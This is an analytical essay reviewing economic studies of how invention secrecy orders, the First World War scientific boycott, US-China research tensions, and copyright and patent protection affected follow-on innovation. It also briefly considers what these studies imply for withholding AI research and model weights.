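To judge whether the programme worked, Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, including "radar", "penicillin" and "fission". Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents in open patents and in Google's scanned books grew no faster than the use of other new words. It then jumped and stayed higher. Words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump in the books. Gross concludes that the orders were relatively effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

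Keeping an invention out of American books is a narrower achievement than keeping it from the enemy. A spy who copied a radar design would send it home, not publish it. Gross had no data on espionage or on what German and Japanese laboratories knew. Even perfect secrecy would have prevented no harm if the enemy had already made the same discovery or lacked the factories to use it.

The timing of the jump also leaves unclear how much effect the secrecy orders had, because some increase in 1945 was likely even without them. The government classified its own military research during the war, which would have kept many of the same words out of print, and peace gave companies and authors new reasons to write about military technology.

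Gross also excluded the most sensitive inventions, those from the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, because the 1945 rescission did not apply to them. A list of these inventions contains 1,073 patent applications, and half of those granted took almost 12 years or longer. Excluding them makes sense for measuring follow-on innovation, since they don't fit the comparison between long and short secrecy. But it also means we can learn little about nuclear weapons, which have a separate history of leaks and rediscovery, from the study's evidence of effective secrecy.

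### The Invention Secrecy Act

The wartime powers would have lapsed when peace formally returned. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that the coming treaty with Japan would then have triggered disclosure of the inventions that were still secret. Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which remains in force. Orders now last one year, but the government can renew them indefinitely. Inventors may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

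Patent office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to the relevant agency. The current list is classified. A list from 1971, since released, included chemical weapons but also inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators. An inventor who doesn't know why the government objected will find it hard to contest the objection. The Act also allows claims for compensation, but a congressional report in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real".

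Secrecy orders are now much rarer than during the war, although their number has recently risen. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of US patent office figures, lists 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 125 the year before. That was about one order for every 1,300 applications, based on the office's application totals (USPTO, 2026). Because the office rescinds few orders, 6,471 were in effect at the end of the year. None of the new orders in 2024 applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 in 2023.

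Nestor argues that changes to patent law have weakened the Act. American inventors can publish an invention and still apply for a patent within a limited period, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. A secrecy order issued after publication cannot keep the invention from foreign readers, but it can still delay the patent.

Some politicians have wanted to use secrecy orders more widely. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the patent office asked for comments on extending the orders to inventions important to America's economic security. Companies and lawyers' groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and push research away from the American patent system.

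### Later evidence from the patents behind secret inventions

Modern secrecy orders are difficult to study because an invention can't receive citations while it is secret. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) instead studied the older, public patents that the secret inventions had built on.

Suppose two older radar patents have each received three citations. A different new invention then builds on each patent, and the government orders one of these inventions kept secret. If inventors need to see the secret invention to take the next step, the patent it built on should receive fewer citations from then on than the other older patent.

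De Rassenfosse and colleagues built such pairs in two stages. They began with patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under a secrecy order, leaving out those with foreign owners. They matched each secret patent to open patents with the same technical class and application year, drawn from the files of examiners who had handled at least one secret patent. They then paired older patents cited by the secret patents with older patents cited by the open ones. The two patents in a pair had to have the same class, the same application year and the same number of citations up to the year the secrecy order began, and either both had American owners or both had foreign owners.

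Short secrecy orders made little difference, because ordinary applications in those years also stayed unpublished for about two years. The main analysis therefore covers orders lasting more than three years. It compares 505 older patents that secret inventions built on with 1,244 that open inventions built on.

While the secrecy orders were in force, the older patents that the secret inventions built on received 1.35 fewer citations on average. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a 41% reduction, relative to the average across both the affected and comparison patents (3.31). Relative to the comparison patents alone (3.72), the reduction is about 36%, and a statistical model designed for counts gives 29%. If citations are a fair guide, the number of later inventions in the affected lines of research therefore probably fell by roughly a third.

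Two checks support the result. For orders that lasted less than a year, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, as expected if secrecy caused the losses. This test is imperfect because inventions under short orders were probably less sensitive. The number of later patents with similar text also fell by about a quarter, so the result does not depend only on which citations examiners or applicants chose.

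The decline might also reflect follow-on inventions that were made but never appeared as patents. Companies in sensitive fields may have stopped filing, or their follow-on work may have come under secrecy orders too. To test this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues counted citations from defence contractors and other companies separately. Contractors were the most likely to know about secrecy orders and to receive them, but citations from other companies fell more (by 0.90, compared with 0.60). Citations also fell in technical classes that had received no secrecy orders. Hidden follow-on work may explain some of the decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

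The researchers also found a clear loss of citations from inventors more than 1,000 kilometres from the older patent's owner, but no significant loss from those within 100 kilometres. Nearby inventors may have worked on similar problems or learned from personal contacts, while distant ones relied more on published patents. A secrecy order both keeps the patent unpublished and stops the inventor from discussing the invention at conferences and trade shows, and the study can't separate the two effects.

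De Rassenfosse and colleagues see the fall in follow-on work as a sign that the Act achieves its purpose of hiding technology. But they excluded foreign citations, so their estimate shows that the orders held back American inventors. It provides no direct evidence about the foreign governments the Act is meant to protect inventions from.

Like Gross, the later study found that secrecy can reduce follow-on innovation. Both found weaker effects among defence contractors, though Gross looked at contractors that owned the secret inventions and the later study looked at contractors that were potential users. Both findings would make sense if people inside the defence industry could learn about secret work in other ways.

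The two effects are not directly comparable. The 15% in Gross's study is the difference in the chance of receiving any citation between longer and shorter secrecy during a world war. The 41% is a reduction in the number of citations of an earlier patent, and it compares at least three years of secrecy with none. The second comparison is closer to the choice between withholding an invention and publishing it, but it covers only lines of research that had already attracted follow-on work.

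The studies differ more on whether citations recovered. Gross found that the gap faded after a few years. In the later study, it widened from 1.35 citations when the secret patent was published to 2.48 five years later. This may be because the wartime inventions became public together, when American companies were turning military technology into civilian products. The later inventions were published one at a time, sometimes after a decade or more, and by then other inventors may have turned to other work.

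## Scientists cut off from foreign research

A secrecy order usually hides one invention that officials consider important, but the First World War cut scientists off from nearly all recent research in enemy countries, important or not. This let Iaria and colleagues study which part of that research scientists missed most.

### How science split into two camps

Hostility grew quickly between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central Powers, led by Germany. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, published a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Prominent chemists on both sides worked on poison gas. After the fighting stopped, Allied scientists founded the International Research Council, which shut scientists from the Central Powers out of scientific associations and most conferences. The boycott weakened over time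 and ended in June 1926.

Librarians at Harvard stamped each journal issue on arrival, so Iaria and colleagues could measure how late foreign research reached one of the richest American universities. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry arrived about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Wartime issues of a German physics journal reached the University of Heidelberg late too, but the delay was far shorter than at Harvard, so disruption at German publishers cannot be the main reason for Harvard's long waits.

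Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. When the congresses resumed, organisers barred Germans from all of them in 1919 and from about half as late as 1925. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 but none in 1920 or 1924.

### Citations and paper titles

Iaria and colleagues examined the references in 35,126 papers published in leading journals between 1905 and 1930 to see whether the split changed what scientists read. For each paper, they calculated what share of its references to work from the preceding five years went to research from the author's own country, friendly foreign countries and the enemy camp.

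After 1914, the enemy camp's share of citations fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share. Since the three shares add up to 100%, the estimates imply that the enemy share roughly halved, from about 25% to 13%, while the home share rose from about 60% to 70%. Iaria and colleagues describe the 22-point change as a decline of about 85%, but that figure includes the rise in the home share as well as the fall in the enemy share. Papers from neutral countries showed no such turn away from foreign research.

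Scientists in the two camps also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using latent semantic analysis, which treats words such as "manifold" and "topology" as related if they tend to appear in similar contexts. They measured how closely each title resembled the most similar recent title from each group of countries. Similarity to enemy research fell by about 0.5 standard deviations relative to similarity to home research, while similarity to research from friendly foreign countries did not change significantly. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, hardly changed the result.

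Divergence isn't necessarily bad for science, because two groups working on different problems might discover more together than two groups working on the same ones. So the researchers had to look at what scientists produced to find out whether isolation did harm.

### The effect on discoveries

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. They measured how much each field in each country had relied on frontier research from the enemy camp before the war, and tested whether the more reliant scientists published less afterwards. They defined frontier research as papers that eventually ranked in the top 1%, 3% or 5% of their field by citations.

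American biochemists, who had relied heavily on German work, published about 0.15 fewer papers a year after 1914 relative to American biologists, a drop of about a third. Italian physicists were among the most dependent on research from the enemy camp. They published 0.28 fewer papers a year, a drop of 55%, relative to a field that had relied only on frontier research from home.

The table shows how the estimated loss depends on the definition of the frontier. Each figure is the change in a scientist's yearly publications, in standard deviations, if the share of prewar references to enemy frontier research were 100% instead of zero. No field came close to 100%, so the figures are useful only for comparing rows. The stricter estimates compare scientists only with others in the same field and camp, such as American biologists with British ones.

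| Definition of the frontier | Main estimate | Stricter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of papers | −1.73 | −1.67 |
| Top 3% of papers | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Top 5% of papers | −0.38 | −0.69 |

In the main estimates, losing top 1% research did at least twice as much damage as losing the same amount of top 3% research. In the stricter estimates, it did only 1.5 times as much, and the margins of error overlap in both sets of estimates. Losing better research did more damage in both sets, but it is less certain that it did twice as much.

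The isolated scientists also made fewer major discoveries. Iaria and colleagues treated each Nobel Prize nominee's most cited paper from before the last nomination as the work that had earned the nomination. In fields like American biochemistry, a scientist's chance of publishing such a paper in a given year fell by about 0.001, which was as large as the prewar chance itself. The size of this effect is uncertain because such papers are rare, and the sample included only 234 nominees.

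The damage seems to have reached industry. Relative to biologists, American biochemists introduced fewer new technical words in their papers' titles (by 0.07 standard deviations) and fewer that later appeared in patents (by 0.05). The patent search covered the period from 15 to 30 years after each paper, so some of the lost technology would have appeared only in the 1940s and 1950s.

Scientists with above-median output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest. But they had more to lose, and the less productive scientists lost a larger share of their prewar output.

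### Could the war itself explain the decline?

The war delayed journals, but it also took away graduate students and drew scientists into military work. These other disruptions would bias the results only if they were worse in the fields that had relied on enemy research.

Iaria and colleagues found little sign of this. The decline remained when they adjusted for combat on a country's territory and for military and civilian deaths, and when they left out chemists. They also matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their sample and found that the scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at unusual rates. These scientists also published less in journals from their own camp, so their output did not fall only because they could not publish in enemy journals. Within the United States, where no battles took place, the fields that had relied on enemy research had been gaining on the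 others before 1914 and fell behind afterwards, though this change in trend was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Two results leave more room for doubt. First, scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less, though their drop was about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on enemy research. A drop is plausible because their journals came late too, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or, in most versions, from the larger drop. Second, the scientists who had relied on enemy research had not caught up by 1930, although the boycott had ended and German journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war. Perhaps a field that misses a decade of contact loses students and habits of collaboration that take much longer to rebuild. Something else may also have held these fields back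 in the 1920s.

### Translations after the fall of Communism

The collapse of Communism in Eastern Europe allows a test in the opposite direction, because it removed a decades-old barrier. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) used data on 800,000 translations and found that translations from Western languages into the languages of Communist countries rose fourfold after the collapse and quickly approached Western levels. Translations between those countries' languages fell by two thirds.

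The speed of the change suggests that many readers had wanted Western books and could not get them. The increase was largest in the applied and social sciences, and the Soviet satellites and Baltic countries caught up more fully than the rest of the Soviet Union. But a translation only makes knowledge available, and does not show that anyone used it to make a discovery. The end of Communism also brought new publishers and new tastes, so the end of censorship does not explain all of the fourfold rise.

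### Tensions between the United States and China

In an LSE blog article, Iaria and colleagues applied their findings to a plan by the first Trump administration to keep Chinese citizens out of sensitive research at American universities. The measures the administration actually took were much milder than a wartime boycott. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began investigating foreign influence on its grant holders. A few months later the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which it described as a campaign against economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. The department brought only 77 cases before ending the programme in 2022, but many scientists became wary of working with China.

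*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on researchers in China. It compared 23,662 researchers who had often written papers with Americans but never with Europeans to 17,858 who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. After 2018, the first group's total output fell by only about 1% relative to the second group's, but its citations fell by about 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9%.

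The affected researchers found new co-authors outside the United States, but these had weaker citation records, which probably explains why the quality of the work fell more than the quantity. The most cited third of researchers lost about 13% of their citations, and the middle third about 6%. Researchers whose American partners had usually been the last-named author, who in most sciences is the senior scientist guiding the project, published 23% fewer papers in top journals. Those whose American partners had played supporting roles published as much as before.

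Losing an American partner also reduced scientists' output by more than that partner's share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors is American, a proportional loss would be a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss in top journals was about four times the proportional amount, or a whole paper in this example.

They then apply this ratio to all of China. American collaborations accounted for 12% of the country's top-journal output in 2017 and 7% in 2021. Multiplying that 5-point drop by four gives a loss of 20%, or about 12,000 papers in 2021. This figure is much less reliable than the others because it rests on the assumptions that the ratio holds for every Chinese researcher and that American policy caused the entire drop in collaboration, including during the pandemic. Aghion and colleagues directly measured a loss of about 355 top-journal papers a year,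 roughly 1% of the national total.

Even the direct estimates depend on statistical adjustments for differences between the two groups. Without these adjustments, the groups' earlier trends were often not parallel. Aghion and colleagues also note that Moxin Li and Yang Wang found a considerably smaller loss using a similar design.

American science suffered as well. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a study of the NIH investigations, followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. It found that those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. Their citation impact fell by 10%, according to ABC 17 News. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that the United States and China both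 published less than the rest of the world in the most affected fields in 2019 and 2020. Scientists interviewed for the research described losing talented colleagues and access to laboratories and equipment.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) studied the wider deterioration in US-China relations from 2016. It compared references to American and British research in 2.1 million papers by teams in China. The American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5% of its usual level. For recent work in the top 1%, it fell by 3.2 points. American teams cited Chinese research about as often as before.

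Flynn and colleagues argue that a change in citing habits alone would have reduced citations to all American papers equally, so Chinese scientists were probably learning less about the newest work. This is plausible but not certain, because an author who wants to avoid citing Americans can drop a recent paper more easily than a standard reference.

Flynn and colleagues studied Chinese scientists who had cited American research, which they could still read online. Those who had relied on it most showed no clear fall in output by 2019. Aghion and colleagues did find losses, but they studied scientists who had written papers with Americans, and followed them for two more years. The comparison suggests that losing a collaborator does more harm than reading less of a country's work, which fits the view of Iaria and colleagues that access to journals cannot replace personal contact with leading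 scientists.

Flynn and colleagues found the clearest damage inside the United States. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers there fell by 8% to 11%, and they were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and more of them chose other English-speaking countries. By a rough estimate, the United States lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019.

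Both countries therefore lost research. China's total loss from broken collaborations was probably larger, because about 146,000 researchers in China had American collaborators in 2018, while 99,000 in the United States had Chinese ones. The United States also lost students and researchers who might have spent their careers there. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian research institute ASPI, reports that collaboration between the two countries on critical technologies peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, although the United States is still China's largest partner. Papers and citations cannot show how much espionage the American measures prevented.

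### Restricting only the most advanced work

Restricting only the most advanced research may limit the damage less than a government would hope. A rough calculation from First World War data suggests that restricting the top 1% of research could do most of the harm of restricting the top 3%. In the sample that Iaria and colleagues used, about 1.3% of the average paper's recent references went to top 1% research from the enemy camp, and 2.9% went to top 3% research. Multiplying these shares by the main estimates in the table gives a loss of about 0.022 standard deviations for the top 1% and 0.023 for the whole of the top 3%, so the top 1% would account for nearly all of the damage. On the stricter estimates, it would account for about two thirds.

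American measures reduced the affected Chinese researchers' top-journal papers far more than their total output. This gives a country that wants to slow a rival a reason to target frontier research. But the country imposing the restrictions may lose frontier research too, as scientists on both sides did after 1914.

A narrow rule may also affect people it does not target. Flynn and colleagues found that students and scientists began to turn away from the United States before the main policies took effect. So did people whom investigators were unlikely to target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Flynn and colleagues attribute this mostly to a sense of hostility. Clearer rules about which research is off limits might therefore reduce the damage, but the study did not test that.

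Officials would also have trouble recognising the top 1% of papers in advance. Iaria and colleagues identified them from almost a century of citations. Officials deciding at publication would miss some papers that later proved most important and restrict others that few people would have used.

Restrictions could instead target papers because they are dangerous, regardless of their importance. The wartime evidence is of little use for estimating how much this would hinder research, since scientists lost access to an entire camp's research and not to a few hazardous papers in an otherwise open literature. If few other researchers need a dangerous result, withholding it could hinder them very little. Withholding capability-relevant AI publications is likely to hinder research more, because they would often be among the most useful papers to other researchers.

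## Changes in patent and copyright protection

During the First World War, even Harvard's library could not get German journals on time. Patented and copyrighted knowledge is disclosed but owned, so the owner can limit its use by charging for it or refusing permission. By contrast, outsiders cannot read a recipe that a company keeps secret.

In practice, patent and copyright protection overlaps with secrecy. A handbook that a college can't afford is effectively withheld from its chemists, and a patent may leave out details that others need to make the invention work.

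Most of the evidence comes from events that suddenly let others use patented or copyrighted knowledge, so the studies measure the harm from protection by what happened when it ended.

### German science books in American libraries

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) studies a wartime programme that let American publishers reprint German science books. American scientists relied on these books, and most could read them in German. The supply stopped in mid-1941 because the State Department prohibited payments to Germany and the Nazi government forbade German publishers to ship new orders. In July 1942, President Roosevelt authorised the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of seized enemy property, to take over German-owned copyrights.

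The Custodian let American publishers bid for licences to reprint the books. Each licence lasted six months, after which the Custodian could license the same book to a competitor, so no publisher could count on a monopoly. The publishers made exact copies of the German text, usually 200 to 500 at a time. Prices fell by 25% on average and sometimes by much more. According to the NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018), the price of a set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry dropped from $2,000 to $400.

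To find out whether cheaper books led to more research, Biasi and Moser counted the later publications that cited those books. Their data, described in a working paper (Biasi and Moser 2017), cover 283 reprinted books in chemistry and mathematics and their citations from 1920 to 1970. They left out physics because many physicists had gone to work on secret projects.

The programme could benefit authors writing in English, most of them in the United States, but few of those writing in other languages. English-language citations rose from 0.26 per book per year before 1942 to 0.57 afterwards, while citations in other languages rose from 0.30 to 0.39. The estimated difference between the two increases is 0.21 citations per book per year, or 80% of the pre-1942 English-language level.

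American science also expanded after the war, so English-language authors might have cited more German books anyway. Biasi and Moser therefore compared the reprinted books with Swiss books on the same subjects, which were also mostly in German. The Custodian could not license Swiss books because Switzerland was neutral. They subtracted the extra rise in English-language citations to the Swiss books from the extra rise for the reprinted books. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports the published result as 0.202 more English-language citations per book per year, an increase of 67%.

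The 67% figure is less precise than it looks, because in the working paper this comparison matched 214 reprinted books with only 39 Swiss ones, so a handful of Swiss books could change it considerably. American publishers also chose which books to reprint, presumably favoring those they expected to sell. But citations to the two groups had followed similar trends until 1942, and the result held up when Biasi and Moser allowed for different growth rates across research fields.

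The estimated increase first becomes clear in 1947, five years after the programme began, and stays high until 1970. Lending cards from the Stanford library fit this pattern, with first loans of the reprinted books peaking around 1955. Scientists evidently needed years to find the books, learn from them and publish. The long delay also gave other postwar changes more time to affect the comparison.

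It is harder to say how much of the effect came from price. Biasi and Moser (2018) report in the abstract of a later working paper that each 10% fall in a book's price was associated with 43% more citations, a figure that the published abstract omits. If that relationship were proportional, the average price cut of 25% would have more than doubled citations, well above the 67% increase they found. The programme also put new copies on sale when German publishers could ship none, so part of the effect may have come from the books being available at all.

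The evidence on who benefited is better. By 1956 the libraries of Ohio State, Oregon and Virginia universities held substantial numbers of the reprinted books, while the Swiss books remained concentrated in two wealthy research libraries, at Yale and in Chicago. Before 1942, 64% of the citations to the reprinted mathematics books came from the Northeast and Chicago. Afterwards, citations spread to the South and West. Places within 25 miles of a reprinted book also gained more citing papers and more new mathematics PhDs than places further away. However, libraries chose what to buy, so universities that were already expanding may have bought more books. The comparison also included few distant places, since 87 of the 101 locations were within 25 miles of a copy.

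Mathematicians gained far more than chemists. English-language citations to the mathematics books rose from about 0.2 per book per year before 1942 to 1.9 in 1956, while those to the chemistry books only roughly doubled, to 0.47. Biasi and Moser attribute this to the fact that mathematicians need little more than pen and paper, while chemists with a cheap handbook still need a laboratory. Five of the mathematicians who wrote these books had emigrated to the United States, where they could promote their work, but excluding their books did not remove the effect.

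### Permission to use patents

Under compulsory licensing, a government lets firms use a patent without its owner's consent. Patents are already public, so this changes only what firms may do with them, whereas the reprints changed what scientists could read.

After the First World War, the United States held more than 4,500 chemical patents confiscated from enemy owners. Between 1919 and 1926, a body acting for the government licensed 727 of them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow branches of chemistry where firms received at least one licence with almost 7,000 where they received none. American inventors later patented about 20% more in the licensed branches. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase, so general progress in those branches probably does not explain the result.

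The size of the effect is less certain. The patent office can file one patent under several branches. When Moser and Voena counted only the main branch, the increase shrank to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although each additional licence was still associated with more patents. Firms also chose which patents to license and may have favoured fields where demand was strong or American chemists were weak. However, an estimate based on every patent the firms could have licensed was only slightly smaller than the main one.

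The full effect took eight to nine years to appear, even though anyone could read the patents and the licences were cheap. Many of the patents did not contain enough information to make the product. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a German gout drug from its patent and failed. In its application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, the German company BASF had left out critical details, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Part of the knowledge was still withheld, so the licences were of little use until American chemists had worked out the rest.

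Much of that learning seems to have happened inside the firms that held the licences. Du Pont produced about four times as many additional patents after receiving licences itself as it did after other firms received licences in the same branches. Moser and Voena do not treat this as a causal estimate, because Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields it already planned to pursue.

The American government opened a much larger collection of patents in 1956, to settle an antitrust lawsuit against the Bell System, the country's dominant telephone company. Bell agreed to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. These made up 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, and more than half were outside telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with similar patents held by others and found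 a lasting increase in follow-on innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

The working-paper version by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) put the increase at 17% over the first five years, or about 1,000 additional citations. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32%, while large, old companies increased theirs by only about 6%, probably because large companies could already negotiate licences. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reproduces figures in which citations to Bell's patents and to the matched patents moved together until 1956, separated, and came back together around 1960 or 1961. Bell's patents were expiring by then, so free licences made less difference.

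Telecommunications saw no increase, even though the lawsuit was about that market. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so an inventor could use Bell's patents for free and still have no one to sell to. Bell did not control other markets in this way. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

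### Easier and earlier reading

Two other changes made patents easier to read or made them public sooner, but kept inventors' right to exclude competitors, so they are better evidence of the value of disclosure itself.

Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full collection of American patents had to go to Washington or to one of a few patent libraries, of which there were 20 in 1975. The patent office then set out to open at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around new patent libraries with areas in the same state around libraries that held other government documents. Within 15 miles of a new patent library, patenting rose by 8% to 20%. The paper's preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 more patents a year for every 100,000 people.

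Libraries applied to join the scheme, so the same pattern could have arisen if librarians applied when they foresaw a local boom. Furman and colleagues cannot rule this out, but the details suggest that reading patents caused the effect. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where inventors say that patents contain useful information. It came mainly from patents using technical words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country, which is what we would expect if inventors were learning of distant ideas. It also weakened more than 50 miles from a library, which is about as far as anyone would travel to one.

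Older collections may have had a similar effect. *Books Go Public* (Buonanno, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2024) studies nineteenth-century Italy, where the state expropriated monastic libraries and moved their manuscripts into public ones. Towns that received manuscripts later produced more patents, and most of the increase came in towns that already had a library.

The other change was the American law, described above, that made patent applications public sooner. A working paper by Hegde and colleagues uses 316,563 American applications and their European counterparts to estimate that the law raised citations over the following ten years by 14.7% and cut the wait for early citations by 25% to 29%. Even before the law changed, the European versions were public at 18 months, so inventors who searched abroad could have read them. Publishing something previously unavailable anywhere could therefore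 have a larger effect.

Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose earlier publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. Congress compromised by letting applicants keep an application secret until the patent was granted if they gave up protection abroad. Hegde and colleagues found the largest increases in citations in the fields where most applicants took this option. Disclosure therefore seems to have helped others most in the fields where applicants most valued secrecy.

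Earlier disclosure can also help the owner. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that after the change, biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner on average.

### Control of research inputs

Model weights are more like a laboratory material than a book, because later researchers use them directly in their work. Human genes are a useful comparison. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing the genome. *Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* describes the two efforts as a kind of controlled experiment in proprietary and open innovation.

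The public Human Genome Project released its sequences for anyone to use. Celera used contracts to restrict its data. Researchers could see the data if they agreed not to share it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. Celera's control over a gene lasted at most about two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene.

In a 2013 study, Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced with genes that were already public. She found roughly 20% to 30% less follow-on scientific research and product development, such as diagnostic tests, on Celera's genes. The gap persisted after Celera's control ended. Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public.

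Bhaven Sampat and Williams later studied patents on genes and found no such loss. Patented genes had attracted more research even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with other genes would have hidden any harm. They instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also made use of the differences between examiners, some of whom grant patents more readily than others, so that the outcome depends partly on luck. Neither method showed that patents had an important effect on later research or products.

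Disclosure may explain the difference. An applicant for a gene patent has to describe the gene, and Sampat and Williams could study only applications that the patent office had published. Researchers could therefore read about a gene whether its patent was granted or rejected, and the only difference was whether somebody owned it. Celera's contracts restricted the information itself. A scientist who had signed one could not put the sequence in a shared database for others to combine with their own, and a company had to negotiate with Celera before it knew whether a gene was worth pursuing.

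The two studies do not prove this explanation. Celera was a single company with its own terms, while gene patents had many owners, some of whom may never have enforced them against academic scientists. Survey evidence on gene patents is also mixed. *Continental drift* cites a 2001 survey in which 53% of American laboratories had decided against developing or performing a test because of a patent, but it also cites studies that found patents rarely hampered research. These findings need not conflict with those of Sampat and Williams. If ten laboratories drop a test and the patent's owner keeps selling it, the test is still on the market, but patients can get it only from the owner.

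Weakening patents could even push owners towards secrecy. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent unmodified human DNA, as *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* explains. But *Ethical, legal, and social issues in the Earth BioGenome Project* notes that in many countries the law may still protect sequence data as a trade secret or as part of a database. A company that can't patent a sequence has more reason to keep it private. Judging by the Celera evidence, that could harm later research more than the patent would have.

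Restrictive terms can reduce research even when everyone knows how to make the research tool. DuPont controlled patents on techniques for engineering mice, including a mouse prone to cancer, and had asked academic users for a share in whatever they later discovered. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the National Institutes of Health to let academic scientists use the mice on much easier terms. Fiona Murray and colleagues compared later citations to papers on these mice with citations to papers on other laboratory mice. Follow-on research increased after the agreements, and much of the increase came from scientists and institutions new to the mice and from new lines of work. A study of established users alone would have missed much of the research that the earlier terms had prevented. If restrictions kept scientists from ever experimenting with an open-weight model, the lost research would be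 similarly easy to overlook.

Patents also do more harm in some fields than Sampat and Williams found for genes. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied patents challenged in the federal appeals court that hears patent cases. The court assigns judges at random, and some are more inclined to strike patents down, so it may uphold one patent and invalidate a similar one by chance. When the court invalidated a patent, later citations to it rose by about 50%. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions, and it came from small firms building on large firms' patents. As Watzinger and colleagues point out, a patent reaches court only if it is important and somebody is willing to challenge it, so the average patent probably blocks less follow-on work.

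A 50% rise in follow-on work after protection ends implies that protection had reduced it by 33% (1 − 1/1.5). The table converts the other results in the same way. This conversion assumes that imposing protection exactly reverses the effect of removing it.

| Event | Rise in follow-on work | Implied loss under protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reprinting of German science books | 67% | 40% |
| Court invalidation of patents | 50% | 33% |
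| Licensing of German chemical patents | 20% | 17% |
| Free licences for Bell's patents | 17% | 15% |

By comparison, Williams estimates a loss of 20% to 30% for Celera, and the estimates for modern compulsory secrecy range from 29% to 41%. So ownership does not always cause a smaller loss than withholding, even though anyone may read a patent. The loss depends heavily on whether the people who would build on the knowledge can get a licence. Small firms facing a large owner often can't, so a patent may restrict them nearly as much as a secret would.

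### The incentive to discover

Opening existing knowledge almost always appears beneficial in these studies, partly because they look at work that was finished before it was opened. A chemist who published a handbook in 1931 had already done the work by 1942, and Bell had already invented the transistor. If governments regularly opened protected knowledge, authors and companies would expect it and might invest less in new work. A study that counts citations to existing books and inventions can't detect those that never appeared as a result.

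Some evidence suggests that this loss is real. Biasi and Moser cite research on nineteenth-century Italy, where the timing of Napoleon's victories determined which states adopted copyright. The states with copyright produced more and better operas. In medicine, *Sorry you asked* describes a study in which exclusive rights were associated with faster revenue from licences, which suggests that exclusivity may sometimes bring a diagnostic test to patients sooner. But this is only a correlation, and owners may be granting exclusive rights to the most promising tests.

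The loss was probably small for the German science books, because scientists usually hand their copyrights to a publisher without payment and most want as many readers as possible. Bell was also unusual. Its follow-on work declined after 1956, though by less than other companies' work increased. Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was limited because regulators set Bell's profits as a return on its investment, so giving away patents cost it little. A company that made its money by selling its inventions might have cut back much more.

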